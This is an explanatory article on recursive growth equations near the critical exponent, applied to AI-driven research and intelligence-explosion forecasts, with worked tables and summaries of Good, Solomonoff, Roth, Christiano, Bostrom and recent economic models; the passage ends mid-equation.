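# Recursive growth models near the critical exponent, and forecasting when the exponent is uncertain

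## Growth that feeds on itself

In a recursive growth model, the current level of a quantity helps determine how fast it grows. Economists use such models to study population and technology over very long periods of history. More recently, economists and AI researchers have used them to study what happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the simplest family of these models, long-run behavior depends on a single number, the growth exponent. If the exponent is below one, the percentage growth rate keeps falling; if it is exactly one, growth is exponential; and if it is above one, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

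### Two feedback loops

The older case concerns people and ideas. When people think of a better plough or a way to drain a marsh, the same land supports more people, who then have more ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recalls that the economist Michael Kremer studied this loop over the last million years and found that the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size at the time.

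The newer loop is in AI research. AI systems already write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them, and a better system does more of this work or does it sooner. For example, if researchers find a way to run an AI system on half the computing power, the chips that ran a thousand automated researchers can run two thousand, all of which can look for the next efficiency gain.

Humans can be part of this loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats self-improvement as a property of the whole system of models, staff, computers and testing procedures that turns one generation of AI into the next. It is hard to measure how much of that system's work AI now does. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that, by mid-August 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every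 human working day. This figure measures running time rather than discoveries, and OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown and that people still steered the work.

A loop does not guarantee acceleration either. An improvement makes later research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements, so the next one takes more effort. Burtsev compares the two effects. If the productivity effect is larger, a small gain leads to a bigger one in the next generation, and the system is self-amplifying. If the added difficulty is larger, the gain fades from one generation to the next. This comparison does not determine how fast progress is. A laboratory with a huge budget can make rapid progress while every gain fades, and a self-amplifying process can begin too slowly to distinguish from ordinary progress.

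### Levels, rates and doubling times

A rate equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes in terms of how much of it there already is. A herd with plenty of grass is the standard example: twice as many animals have twice as many young, so the herd gains animals twice as fast. Other loops need not keep that proportion. Doubling the stock may raise the gain by less than double, or it may quadruple it. One equation covers all these cases:

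dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

A is the quantity that grows, such as population, technology or the efficiency of AI software. Its rate of change, dA/dt, is measured in units per month or per year. The constant c scales this rate, and the power 1+ε (ε is "epsilon") is the growth exponent. With an exponent of 1, doubling A doubles the rate, as with the herd. Doubling A quadruples the rate when the exponent is 2, multiplies it by about 1.4 when the exponent is ½, and leaves it unchanged when the exponent is 0. The exponent is written as 1+ε so that ε is its distance from 1, the value at which the long-run behaviour changes in kind.

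"Growth" can mean the absolute rate of increase, dA/dt, or the proportional growth rate, which is dA/dt as a share of the current amount, A. With an exponent of ½, a quantity can run through the squares, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, at equal intervals. The increases are 3, 5, 7 and 9. As percentages they are 300, 125, 78 and 56, so growth is accelerating in the first sense and slowing in the second.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^ε. Its value at the starting date is the current growth rate, g. If ε is zero, A drops out and the growth rate stays at g. As A grows, the growth rate rises if ε is positive and falls if ε is negative.

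The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. At a steady growth rate g, it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g, so the 4.5-month doubling time that Li and colleagues use for their illustrations corresponds to a g of 0.154 a month. When the growth rate changes, this formula gives only the time a doubling would take if the rate stayed constant. With ε at 0.39, another of their illustrative values, the rate rises during the doubling, and A doubles in 3.94 months. A reported "doubling time of 4.5 months" could mean either the time a doubling would take at the current rate or the time it actually takes. In this example, the choice between them shifts the date at which the model's curve reaches infinity by more than two months.

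Successive doubling times distinguish the kinds of growth more clearly than a graph does. In the table, c is set so that the first doubling takes one year.

| Growth exponent | Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1,023 years |
| ½ | quadratic | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | about 75 years |
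| 1 | exponential | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | faster than exponential | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | just under 2 years |

Each doubling of A requires twice the increase of the one before, but A grows 2^(1+ε) times as fast at each corresponding stage. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. When ε is positive, that factor is below one and the doublings get shorter. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series fits into two years.

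### Good's argument and Solomonoff's arithmetic

The idea that AI might enter such a loop predates the equations for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

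Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He explained in a note that an "explosive" development was one far faster than any science had seen before, so he did not mean anything infinite by the word. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it probably did not.

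In Good's argument, each machine is better than its predecessor, but Good did not estimate how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. Whether the chain leads to an explosion depends on both. The improvements could shrink, for example. If the first successor is one unit better and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds two units. Each generation might also take ten years to build.

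The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled this kind of growth in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and Ord retells the idea in its simplest form. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years, and that AI systems running on those same computers do all the research behind the next doubling. Their hardware is now twice as fast, so they work twice as fast and finish in one year. The next doubling takes half a year, the one after that a quarter of a year, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, and by then the model's computing speed has passed every finite level.

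Solomonoff's own version is less simple and includes spending. The cost of computing halves every four years when only the existing computer scientists work on it, and every two years once an equal number of artificial ones have joined them. A sponsor spends a fixed sum each year on more artificial researchers. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more of them, and they make its cost fall faster. Solomonoff combined these two relations and found that the research community's growth depends on the square of its size. For a large community, this gives a growth exponent of 2, shown in the bottom row of the table.

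In this model, the date of the infinity depends on the budget. If a year's spending at the opening price buys artificial researchers equal to the entire human community, the community's size becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. If it buys a tenth of that, this takes about 11 years, and if it buys a hundredth, about 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the infinity by about 17 years but does not prevent it, because the exponent determines whether the size becomes infinite at all.

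### What an infinity in a model means

Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity, a date T* by which the model's A has passed every finite level. In the simplest version of Solomonoff's model, T* is four years after the start. By the twentieth doubling, computers are about a million times faster than at the start, and the automated researchers have two minutes to design, manufacture and install a new generation of hardware. Some assumption has failed well before then, most obviously that producing a new generation of chips requires only thought.

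Solomonoff likewise wrote that infinities like this one usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, which had held until then only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought that, with a budget that put the infinity 11 years away, growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

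Current modellers interpret their singularities in much the same way. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes A will actually go to infinity. Li and colleagues take their equation from a working paper on automated AI research, which treats the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. World population is still finite a month before 13 November 2026, the date a 1960 paper gave for the best-known singularity.

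A model that must fail at T* may still be a good guide for much of the way there. Exponential models also fail eventually. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and an exponential describes their growth well up to about that point. The usefulness of a curve with a singularity likewise depends on how far real growth follows it. If AI software followed such a curve through a millionfold improvement and then levelled off, the model would have described nearly everything that mattered, but if it left the curve after a threefold improvement, T* would have been close to meaningless. The equation includes no limit on growth, so it can't be used to predict which of these will happen.

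### Slow and fast takeoff

AI risk researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level "takeoff". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described it as happening "fairly rapidly", and much of the later debate is about how rapidly. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, long enough for governments and laboratories to notice it and respond while it is happening. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, so most of the response has to be prepared in advance. These definitions are loose, and they describe how long the transition takes, not the shape of the growth curve.

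Near the critical value, it is difficult in practice to tell which kind of takeoff to expect by measuring the growth exponent. Suppose three processes have growth exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and each needs one year for its first doubling. The second doubling takes 1.07 years in the first process, exactly one in the second and 0.93 in the third, so the outer two differ from the middle one by less than four weeks. Ten doublings take about 14, 10 and 7.5 years. Up to this point, the three processes differ only somewhat in speed. Yet the third has a singularity just under 15 years from the start, and the other two never have one.

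To tell these processes apart early on, an observer would have to time the doublings of AI capability to within a few weeks, on a scale that everyone accepted, and no such measurements exist. Ord calls the behaviour of these feedback loops "exquisitely sensitive" to fine differences near the borderline, and describes the available measurements of intelligence as rough and noisy. If long-run behaviour depends on a parameter that researchers know only roughly, it is unclear what they can forecast.

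## How behaviour changes when the exponent passes one

The growth equation has an exact solution, which gives the size of A at any date for any ε. As ε passes zero, the kind of curve changes abruptly, but the size of A at a given date changes only gradually. Several well-known arguments about intelligence explosions depend on this difference.

### Solving the equation

The rate in dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) changes whenever A changes, which makes A awkward to follow directly. The quantity A^(−ε) is much easier to follow. (When ε is 1, it is just the reciprocal, 1/A.) The chain rule of calculus gives its rate of change as −εA^(−ε−1) times dA/dt, and substituting cA^(1+ε) for dA/dt makes the powers of A cancel:

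d(A^(−ε))/dt = −εc

The right-hand side is a constant, so A^(−ε) follows a straight line. If A starts at A0, then after a time t

A^(−ε) = A0^(−ε) − εct

The current growth rate, g, equals cA0^ε. Dividing through by A0^(−ε) therefore gives (A/A0)^(−ε) = 1 − εgt, and raising both sides to the power −1/ε isolates A:

A(t) = A0(1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

The proportional growth rate at time t is g/(1 − εgt).

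The formula divides by ε, so the case ε = 0 needs its own solution. The equation is then dA/dt = gA, and its solution is the exponential A0e^(gt). Substituting n = 1/ε turns the general formula into A0(1 − gt/n)^(−n), which approaches this exponential as ε shrinks and n grows. Similarly, a bank balance comes closer to an exponential the more often the bank compounds a fixed annual rate.

### Three kinds of growth

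When ε is positive, A^(−ε) shrinks as A grows, so its straight line slopes downwards and reaches zero at a definite date. A^(−ε) can be zero only if A is infinite. The date of the singularity is therefore

T* = 1/(εg)

Before T*, the growth rate of A is 1/ε divided by the time remaining. With ε = 1, A grows at 10 per cent a month when ten months remain and at 100 per cent a month when one month remains.

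Some writers reserve the word "hyperbolic" for ε = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to A, and others use it for any positive ε. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* warned that readers could mistake evidence against ε = 1 for evidence against a singularity. If ε is 0.55, growth is still faster than exponential, and a projection of it reaches infinity in finite time.

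When ε is negative, the minus signs cancel, and the solution is easier to read with |ε|, the size of ε without its sign:

A(t) = A0(1 + |ε|gt)^(1/|ε|)

This is a power of time, the first power at ε = −1 and the square at ε = −½. The percentage growth rate falls, and after a long time it is close to 1/(|ε|t), whatever g was at the start. A still keeps growing and eventually passes every finite level. Groth (2010) calls this "quasi-arithmetic" growth and argues that economists should treat it as a regular form of growth, since it covers the whole range between exponential growth and stagnation.

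### The date of the singularity

Summing the doubling times gives the same formula for T*. Integrating the growth equation from A0 to 2A0 gives the length of the first doubling, (1 − 2^(−ε))/(εg). Each later doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before it, so the doubling times form a geometric series, which has a finite sum only if ε is positive. That sum is the first term divided by one minus the ratio, so the factor 1 − 2^(−ε) cancels, leaving 1/(εg).

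The table uses Li and colleagues' value for g, 0.154 a month, which means a doubling every 4.5 months at the current rate.

| ε | First doubling | Each later doubling is shorter by | T* | Growth in A needed to double the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.48 months | 0.7% | 54 years | about 10^30-fold |
| 0.1 | 4.35 months | 6.7% | 5.4 years | 1,024-fold |
| 0.39 | 3.94 months | 24% | 16.7 months | 5.9-fold |

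The last column follows from the growth rate, cA^ε. Each doubling of A multiplies the rate by 2^ε, so the rate doubles after 1/ε doublings of A. That is fewer than three doublings at ε = 0.39, where an observer would soon notice the acceleration, but a hundred at ε = 0.01. A process with ε = 0.01 is supercritical, but over any range of A that someone might measure, it is almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential.

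For all three exponents, the growth rate has doubled by time T*/2. At ε = 0.39, A is therefore only 5.9 times its starting value after 8.3 months, then grows to infinity in the next 8.3 months.

In T*, g sets the speed of growth and ε sets the shape of the growth curve. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which human history runs a thousand times faster. The growth curve would have the same ε, but g would be a thousand times larger. Two systems that run at very different speeds might therefore share an exponent. For any fixed ε, halving g doubles the time to the singularity.

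The post also applies the formula to the world economy. If output was growing by 0.1 per cent a year in 1 CE, the formula puts the singularity 1,000/ε years later. An ε of 1 would have put it around the year 1001, so the author finds values above 1 hard to defend. This inference depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 0.1 per cent, even an ε of 0.5, which the post goes on to use, puts the singularity around 2001, while at 0.05 per cent the same ε puts it around 4001.

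### What is discontinuous at zero

Any positive ε, however small, gives a singularity, so the long-run classification jumps at ε = 0. But the date of the singularity, T*, moves ever further into the future as ε falls towards zero. At the growth rate in the table, T* is 541 years away when ε is 0.001 and more than five thousand years away when ε is 0.0001.

The forecast for a fixed date does not jump as the exponent passes one. Any fixed date comes before the singularity if ε is small enough, and up to the singularity A varies smoothly with ε. Take a date 10/g from the start, which is 5.4 years at 0.154 a month. By then, exponential growth has multiplied A by about 22,000. With ε = 0.01 the multiple is about 37,650, and with ε = −0.01 it is about 13,800. These last two figures differ by a factor of 2.7, although the first curve reaches infinity at a finite date and the second has a falling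 growth rate. A 10 per cent error in g would change the exponential forecast for that date by the same factor.

The next table follows the same three curves for longer and counts the doublings of A.

| Time from the start | ε = −0.01 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/g (5.4 years) | 13.8 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| 50/g (27 years) | 58.5 | 72.1 | 100 |
| 90/g (49 years) | 92.6 | 129.8 | 332 |
| 100/g (54 years) | 100 | 144.3 | infinite |

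The growth rate, g/(1 − εgt), stays close to g until εgt is a sizeable fraction of one. The curves' growth rates and numbers of doublings therefore differ substantially only at times of order 1/(|ε|g), which is 54 years here. The levels of A diverge sooner, because a modest difference in the number of doublings produces a large ratio between levels. At t = 50/g, the curve with ε = 0.01 is more than two hundred million times as high as the exponential, but by then the exponential has grown by a factor of about 5 × 10^21.

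Even where A depends smoothly on ε, a small error in ε can cause a large error in A. At time t = 10/g, raising ε from 0 to 0.01 increases A by 71 per cent, and raising it from 0 to 0.1 makes A infinite, because 10/g is the singularity date for ε = 0.1. A forecaster can safely treat ε as zero only while |ε|gt is well below one, and predicting the level of A closely also requires |ε|(gt)² to be small. How long a forecaster can use this approximation therefore depends on how far from zero ε might plausibly be.

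### Roth's toy model

Aaron Roth, a computer scientist, used a model of this family in the blog post *Takeoff Speed* to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. In his model, a system does research at a speed equal to its intelligence, I. Its intelligence depends in turn on how much research it has accumulated, R, through some function f:

dR/dt = I and I = f(R)

Combining the two gives dR/dt = f(R). If f(R) = R^a, this is the growth equation with R in place of A and a in place of 1+ε.

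Roth tried several forms of f. With linear returns, f(R) = R, a given amount of research always adds the same amount of intelligence. Both quantities then grow exponentially, and in Roth's step-by-step version intelligence after 1,000 steps is a number more than 300 digits long. With f(R) = R^(2/3), intelligence grows roughly as the square of time. With the square root of R it grows linearly, and with the cube root its growth keeps slowing. Growth is much slower with logarithmic returns. Intelligence is still below 17 after a million steps, and reaching 30 would take several hundred billion.

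Roth concluded from this that an exponential explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns, since any exponent a below 1 gives only polynomial growth. He thought that unlikely and contrary to experience.

Roth's mathematics is right, but growth that is "only polynomial" can still be very fast. With a = 0.99, accumulated research grows as the hundredth power of time. This is the ε = −0.01 curve, which reaches 13,800-fold when the exponential reaches 22,000-fold. That difference would do little to reassure someone worried about fast progress. Roth's argument has force if returns diminish substantially, as with a square root, but very little if they diminish slightly.

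### Christiano's reply

In a reply in the comments under *Takeoff Speed*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that few people who worry about AI expect exponential growth. More often, they expect faster-than-exponential growth until natural resources such as energy and raw minerals run short. He called exponential growth a "knife-edge phenomenon" because it needs an exponent of exactly one. Roth had made the same observation in a postscript, noting that an exponent *a* even slightly above 1 gives a singularity.

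Roth and Christiano disagreed about which kind of returns to treat as normal. Roth treated linear returns, which do not diminish at all, as the best case. Christiano thought this was a mistake. It seemed to him more natural, and more common in practice, for each clever trick to make a system 10 per cent more efficient than to add a fixed amount of efficiency.

The growth exponent depends on whether each trick adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage to intelligence, I. In Roth's model, tricks arrive at a rate proportional to I. If each adds a fixed amount, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If each adds 10 per cent, the gain is also proportional to I, so dI/dt is proportional to I² and the exponent is 2, as in Solomonoff's model of computing costs. Roth accepted that linear feedback becomes more plausible if breakthroughs multiply intelligence.

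Even with multiplicative gains, the exponent may not exceed 1, because later tricks may take more research to find than earlier ones. If the effort needed for the next 10 per cent rises in proportion to I, the exponent falls back to 1. Christiano looked to industry for evidence and wrote that the output of semiconductor technology had grown exponentially while research spending had grown exponentially at a much lower rate, which would put a above 1. He thought such returns were probably common in other industries, but conceded that the data he had in mind did not track research inputs, which made it difficult to draw conclusions.

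Christiano also objected that Roth's system never acquires more machines. Suppose its output is its intelligence multiplied by the number of machines, K, and it spends fixed shares of that output on research and on building more machines. In the long run, accumulated research, R, then grows in proportion to K. If intelligence is R^a, it rises as K^a, so output and the rate at which K increases both rise as K^(1+a). The growth exponent is 1+a, which is above one for any positive a, however steeply the returns to research diminish. Building machines is slow, and Christiano allowed that this route to a singularity might take years rather than weeks.

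Ben Hoffman reached a similar result in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. The AI project in his model divides its effort between improving its own software and earning money to buy hardware, and its intelligence depends on a power of each. Growth is polynomial if the two exponents add up to less than one and exponential if they add up to one. If they add up to more than one, growth ends in a singularity, even if neither input has increasing returns by itself.

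Christiano's knife-edge argument is sound as a claim about the long run. If ε could be any number in some continuous range, the chance that it is exactly zero is nil. Ord points out that this reasoning assumes a power law, and other equations allow other outcomes. The argument is also no reason to reject an exponential as an approximation. Any process with ε between −0.01 and 0.01 looks exponential for decades at the growth rate used here, and ε is much more likely to fall in that range than to be exactly zero.

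### Choosing what to measure

Other readers of Roth's post asked whether the plots should show I. One suggested that R might be a better measure of what a system can do, with I as the speed at which its abilities grow. With square-root returns, R grows as the square of time, while I grows linearly. But for every power law, both quantities switch from slower to faster than exponential growth at the same value of a.

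The size of ε depends on how A is measured. If A has the exponent 1+ε, then for any positive k, A^k has the exponent 1+ε/k and a growth rate g that is k times as large. The sign of ε stays the same, and so does the date of the singularity, because the two factors of k cancel in T* = 1/(εg). A published estimate of ε therefore means little without a definition of A.

Whether growth is exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it. As another commenter noted, if one measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm is also a measure of intelligence, and that grows linearly. A singularity is more robust, because if A goes to infinity at T*, so does its logarithm. Only a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, would remove the singularity.

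### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described takeoff in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) with an equation that looks different. According to *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a later post on the same family of models, Eliezer Yudkowsky had put forward the original version in 2008, and Bostrom refined it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives it in words:

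Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the people working on the system. As the system improves, it does more of the work, until the human contribution is negligible.

Hoffman turns this into the growth equation in two steps. He measures intelligence and optimisation power in the same units, so that a system with twice the intelligence does twice the work. Once the system does nearly all the work, the numerator is simply I. Recalcitrance may change as intelligence rises, and if it is proportional to I^(−ε), then

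dI/dt = cI / I^(−ε) = cI^(1+ε)

If recalcitrance is constant, ε is 0 and growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, ε is −1 and growth is linear. If it falls as 1/I, the exponent is 2 and there is a singularity. The critical case in Bostrom's model is therefore constant recalcitrance, and if recalcitrance follows a power law, any sustained fall, however gentle, puts the system above the threshold.

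The equation also relates progress before and after the system takes over its own development. While a human team of fixed size does all the work, the numerator is constant and dI/dt is proportional to I^ε. After the handover, dI/dt is proportional to I^(1+ε), so the exponent rises by exactly one. If the team had been adding a fixed amount of intelligence each year, growth becomes exponential. If it had been doubling the system's intelligence at regular intervals, growth leads to a singularity.

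Bostrom suggested Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as an example of increasing returns. Hoffman doubts this because chip makers seem to have put more resources into each successive doubling, as Bostrom acknowledged. Regular doubling is weaker evidence of increasing returns when the workforce is growing, because the extra workers may account for the acceleration. Hoffman considers the evidence for falling recalcitrance ambiguous.

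A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak for a different reason, which was that it relied largely on "overhangs", stocks of computing hardware or written material that a new AI system could suddenly exploit. Such a stock is available only once, and the participant thought AI developers had probably used up most of it already. In the growth equation, such a one-off gain can raise A or speed up growth for a time, but it does not change the exponent. The argument for fast growth must then rest on a large increase in optimisation power.

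Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The change in recalcitrance alone does not determine the category, because the duration also depends on g. With ε = 0.39 and a current doubling time of 4.5 months, the singularity is 16.7 months away. With the same exponent, it is 16.7 hours away if the doubling time is 4.5 hours, and 16.7 years away if the doubling time is 4.5 years.

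## Where the exponent comes from in models of research

Roth and Bostrom each assumed a relation between research and intelligence and worked out the resulting growth. Economists start one step earlier, with a research production function, which gives the rate of new discoveries from the number of researchers and their existing knowledge. The growth exponent then has several parts, and different evidence bears on each.

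### The exceptional exponent

Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 has a very simple research production function. If A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ (delta) a constant for the productivity of each researcher, then

dA/dt = δLA

With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation with ε = 0, so technology grows exponentially forever. Earlier growth theory took steady technical progress as given, while Romer's model generated it from research. But growth is exponential only if the exponent on A is exactly one, which is the knife-edge condition that Christiano described.

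Robert Solow, who had built much of the earlier theory, made a similar complaint about other new models. These assumed constant returns to capital, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in machines and buildings always raises output by 1 per cent. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, called this "a very nonrobust assumption" and a poor basis for a theory of growth. Small departures from it change the long-run result. Suppose that output is proportional to capital raised to the power h, that a country invests a fixed share of its output, and that its capital initially grows by 3 per cent a year. If h is exactly 1, capital keeps growing at that rate for ever. If h is 1.05, capital and output become infinite after 667 years, and if h is 0.95, the growth rate has halved by then. Solow thought a theory of innovation was more promising, though he suspected that the existing ones were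 too mechanical.

In 1995 Charles Jones attacked a different consequence of Romer's equation. The growth rate in it is δL, so twice as many researchers should produce twice the growth rate. Research workforces had grown several times over since the Second World War, and growth had not sped up. Jones proposed a more general equation, which Ord and many other modellers of AI research now take as their starting point:

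dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The power λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is ½, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its rate of discovery. The power 1−β describes how existing technology affects the search for more. Better tools speed up the search, but people tend to find the easier ideas first, which slows it. β (beta) measures how much the second effect outweighs the first in percentage terms. Romer's model has λ = 1 and β = 0. If β is ½, doubling A speeds up discovery by 41 per cent, but keeping the percentage growth rate steady would take 100 per cent. If β is above 1, discovery slows in absolute terms as A grows.

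With a fixed number of researchers, ε is −β, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones's explanation for sustained growth was that the number of researchers grows too. The growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). If L grows at a steady rate n, this stays constant when the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λn = βg, and

g = (λ/β)n = rn

The ratio r is the returns ratio. Any positive β gives exponential growth here, so no parameter has to take a special value, but the population must keep growing exponentially, independently of technology. If the population levels off, the supply of researchers eventually does too, and growth fades. If better technology makes the population grow faster, as in the models of long-run history, the threshold applies again.

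### How automation brings the threshold back

AI can change where the researchers come from. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of computing power, K. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The research labour is therefore

L = KA

Substituting this for L in Jones's equation gives

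dA/dt = δK^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δK^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, so ε = λ − β. Since λ = rβ, this equals β(r − 1), so ε is positive when r > 1, or equivalently when λ > β.

When A doubles, ideas become harder to find, so maintaining the same percentage growth takes 2^(1/r) times as much research labour. The doubling also doubles the supply of research labour. With r = 2, maintaining the growth rate takes only about 1.41 times the labour, so growth speeds up. With r = ½, it takes four times the labour, so growth slows down.

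Full automation thus raises the exponent from 1 − β to 1 − β + λ, and whether it then exceeds one depends on how steeply ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good's argument. If r is below 1, machines can keep designing better machines indefinitely without sustaining an explosion.

Even then, automation may matter a great deal, because K can grow. A process just below the threshold cannot accelerate forever by itself, but it greatly amplifies growth in K. If computing power grows at a rate n and r is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at nr/(1 − r), compared with only nr if the work were done by human researchers whose numbers grew at the same rate. With r = 0.9, software efficiency grows at nine times the rate of computing power, ten times as fast as it would with human researchers.

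Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an *efficiency* explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on raising its intelligence. The model also assumes that β stays constant, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before, always by the same factor. If β rose as software improved, that factor would grow and r would fall, and a value of r above 1 measured this year would be weak evidence about the next ten doublings.

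### Why r does not fix the date

Putting ε = β(r − 1) into the formula for the singularity gives

T* = 1/(β(r − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate of A at the moment of full automation. The date therefore depends on β as well as on r. In the table, g is again 0.154 a month, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| λ | β if r = 1.2 | T* if r = 1.2 | β if r = 2 | T* if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
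| 1 | 0.83 | 39 months | 0.50 | 13 months |
| ½ | 0.42 | 78 months | 0.25 | 26 months |
| ¼ | 0.21 | 156 months | 0.125 | 52 months |

A system with r = 2 can reach its singularity later than one with r = 1.2, as the bottom right and top left of the table show. With r held fixed, a larger β brings the date forward, even though it means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. This is because a larger β then comes with a proportionally larger λ, so extra researchers also contribute more, and the gap between λ and β widens.

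When research effort and software efficiency both grow at constant rates, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r but not β, because every pair of λ and β with the same ratio would have produced the same record. Separating λ from β requires data from a period when the growth rate of research effort changed. Progress adjusts to the new rate four times as fast if λ is 1 as it does if λ is ¼. Without such evidence, even a perfect measurement of r would only show which side of the threshold the model is on.

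### Inputs that AI labour cannot replace

AI research also requires experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method involves training models, which takes chips. If the number of automated researchers grows but the number of chips for experiments does not, many of the researchers may have to wait for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions. At higher values, researchers can make up for missing experiments, perhaps by thinking harder about which ones to run. In the table, AI labour grows with A while experiments stay fixed.

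| σ | What more AI labour does to total research effort | Condition for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | effort eventually grows almost in proportion to labour | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | each extra 1 per cent of labour adds s per cent, where s is below 1 | r > 1/s |
| below 1 | effort approaches a ceiling | none: no value of r is high enough |

In the middle row, s also equals labour's share of research spending if the laboratory divides its budget efficiently. If a third of the money goes to labour, r has to exceed 3.

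Growth can still accelerate for a time in the bottom row's case. Suppose that σ is ½ and that labour and experiments start out equally important. Doubling the labour then raises research effort by a third, and unlimited labour would only double it. With r = 4, growth in A accelerates at first, because labour's influence on effort starts at a half and acceleration requires only more than a quarter. That influence shrinks as labour becomes plentiful, falling to a quarter when AI labour has tripled, and from then on the growth rate declines. An observer who measured the exponent during the first doubling would find it above one and could easily predict a singularity that does not occur in the model.

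This argument assumes that better software does not let the same chips run more experiments. If an improvement that lets chips run twice as many researchers also lets them run twice as many experiments, both inputs grow with A, and the condition goes back to r > 1 whatever σ is. If useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, the chips remain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear which case holds, and they describe Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate σ from changes in relative prices as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. It would count against the bottleneck argument if progress kept rising nearly in proportion to AI labour while experimental computing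 power stayed flat.

A shortage of computing power can limit training in a similar way, because some algorithms help only in very large models. In an extreme case considered by Cunningham and colleagues, an AI system's capability equals its training computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress so far has helped more at large scales. This may be because laboratories expected ever larger training runs and looked for algorithms to suit them. Researchers who could not get more chips might look for different algorithms.

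### Automating some of the tasks

Research consists of many tasks, and AI may be able to do only some of them. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

Suppose that the tasks are complements (σ below 1) and that AI can do a fixed 90 per cent of them. As AI labour becomes abundant, people move to the other 10 per cent, and their work there limits total research effort. With σ = ½, effort can rise to at most 100 times what the people could have managed alone. As it approaches that limit, the growth exponent returns to 1 − β. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect. It led earlier authors to think that explosive growth requires automating every task.

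Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that a singularity is possible without full automation if the human share shrinks fast enough. The paper begins from a weakness in the usual equation. Because L is a single number there, some quantity of first-year computer science students must be able to outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead tracks two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. For every 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. With fixed computing power and a fixed human staff, a singularity requires both

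λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

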